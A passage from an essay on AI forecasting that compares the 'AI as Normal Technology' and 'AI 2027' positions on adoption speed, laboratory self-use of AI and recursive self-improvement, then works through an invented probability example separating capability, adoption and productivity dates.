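In a 2025 footnote, they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if developers achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each generation speeds up the next. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, repeats that the framework holds unless such a discontinuity occurs, but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still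 expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than AI capability does, and have founded a research organisation to study the bottlenecks.

### The reply about laboratories

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response makes two arguments about adoption, one stronger than the other.

One argument is that the speed of adoption depends mainly on the boldest users, not the cautious ones. People can consult a chatbot without waiting for their institution to buy anything, and they often do so against company policy. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

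Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such surveys mix serious uses with trivial ones. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 2026 task survey gives them some support, since use falls far short of predictions on some tasks, including prescribing treatment. The date of wide use depends on ordinary users, though bolder ones can show what is possible.

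The stronger argument is that AI companies can adopt their own models quickly. In *AI 2027*, the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model before anyone else. They don't need a customer's approval to have it write code for the next model. According to the reply, worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" there. For research inside laboratories, the gap between the capability date and wide use may be only weeks.

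This argument is about a single industry, but that industry develops AI. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption in hospitals and insurance companies will do little to delay the next model. METR's November study of Anthropic is early evidence that this speedup has begun.

The two sides disagree more about what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to remove the outside obstacles too, for example by helping companies influence officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. Both seem right about some obstacles. AI could prepare a drug application in an hour, but if a regulator wants five-year survival data, the trial takes five years unless the regulator accepts other evidence. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they need robots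 and refitted factories.

The two sides later described their remaining disagreement in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual yearly growth that followed earlier technologies. Slow effects in the first few years are consistent with both views. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes this point against Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

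### How friction can reach the laboratory

Laboratories meet few of the frictions that delay customers, but they have limits of their own, and slow adoption can tighten some of them.

Experiments are one limit on how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed. To go faster, the laboratory needs more computing power or has to learn more from each experiment. AI may also help it learn more by choosing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early.

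Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, also by Lambert, argues more generally that friction will weaken the loop in which models improve their successors. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that automated research could run short of training data. Neither limit depends on how many firms use AI, so a forecaster who considers them important should lengthen the capability timeline regardless of adoption figures.

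Adoption affects AI timelines most directly through revenue. AI companies need enormous sums for chips, and Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that widespread deployment is one of the main ways to justify the spending. If a capability requires four times today's computing power, a company that doubles its computing power every year gets there in two years. If weak sales stretch each doubling to 18 months, it takes three. The capability arrives a year late, even if customers would have taken ten years to adopt it. Investors can shorten the delay by funding chips before the revenue arrives, as they have done so far, or lengthen it by losing patience.

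There is little sign of such a delay yet, since AI revenue and test scores have both beaten most forecasts. It is still concerning that Apollo's economist can't find a payoff, because customers who see no benefit may eventually stop paying.

Slow adoption could also delay AI progress because, in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, developers improve products with what they learn from customers, so each round of progress depends partly on the last one spreading. Second Thoughts contrasts Waymo's cars, which have needed years of careful road trials, with AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might need much less data.

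How much slow adoption delays AI capabilities depends on the task. A laboratory can train a model to write programs or prove theorems without customers, but it can't find out on its own how hospital staff react to a false alarm. Slow adoption should therefore delay AI's ability to run a hospital ward more than its ability to prove theorems.

Slow adoption could instead help capability stay on schedule, because rapid adoption that put many people out of work might bring political limits on training closer. Those limits would affect the capability date directly, while a law about where customers may use AI would mostly affect the wide-use date. Narayanan warns of a stronger backlash if AI researchers simply accept that machines will do much of their work.

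### A worked discount

A forecaster can keep the dates separate by estimating the capability date and the lag separately, then combining them. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a capability will arrive in 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2035, each with a 25% chance. Half of firms will use it two, five or ten years later, each with a one-third chance, and the lag does not depend on the arrival date. That gives 12 equally likely combinations:

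| Capability arrives | Wide use after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2035 | 2037 | 2040 | 2045 |

By the end of 2032, three of the four arrival dates have passed, so there is a 75% chance that the capability exists. Only four of the 12 wide-use dates have passed, so the chance of wide use is 33%. To add the economic date, suppose that the effect on productivity is equally likely to appear three or eight years after wide use.

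| By the end of | AI can do the task | Half of firms use it | Productivity shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 75% | 17% | 0% |
| 2032 | 75% | 33% | 4% |
| 2035 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 2040 | 100% | 92% | 50% |

It is a mistake to push back the capability date by six years, which is slightly more than the average lag. Doing so moves the earliest possible arrival to 2033 and turns a 75% chance by 2032 into zero. A government that planned this way for a dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon, would prepare years too late, because one user with the capability can cause harm even if fewer than half of firms have adopted it.

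Adding a fixed delay also gives the wrong forecast for wide use, where a delay does belong. It puts the chance of wide use by 2032 at 0%, when the true figure is 33%, and the chance by 2036 at 75%, when the true figure is 50%. The earlier estimate is too low and the later one too high because a fixed delay ignores uncertainty about how long adoption takes.

Cutting every probability by the same proportion does no better. Based on the 2032 figures, the multiplier would be 0.44, since 33% is 44% of 75%. Wide use by 2040 would then have a 44% chance instead of 92%, as if firms that had not adopted the technology early never would.

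Separate estimates also show which numbers new evidence should change. Suppose a survey convinces the forecaster that firms never adopt such tools within two years, leaving lags of five and ten years equally likely. The chance of wide use by 2032 falls from 33% to 12.5%, while the chance of the capability stays at 75%. If instead the capability arrives in 2027 and the original lag estimates still hold, the chance of wide use by 2032 rises to 67%.

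The same calculation can include the effect of slow adoption on revenue. Suppose the ten-year lag also means weak sales of today's AI, which delay any capability due after 2028 by two years. The chance that the capability exists by 2030 then falls from 75% to 67%, because the ten-year lag, one of the three, pushes the 2030 arrival to 2032. The chance by 2032 does not change. With these numbers, friction delays the capability, but much less than it delays wide use.

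The weakest assumption is that the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date. If the capability doesn't arrive until 2035, firms will have had years to organise their data and train staff on weaker models, and a stronger model may also be easier to install. If this always cut the lag to two years for a 2035 arrival, the chance of wide use by 2037 would rise from 67% to 83%. An early arrival could catch firms unprepared and lengthen the lag.

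The lags should also differ between tasks. Around 80% of American computer programmers already use AI at work, so a better coding model reaches people who know how to use it, and the lag is probably two years or less. Medical secretaries work under strict privacy rules and only 16.8% of them use AI, so ten years is a more reasonable guess for their tasks.
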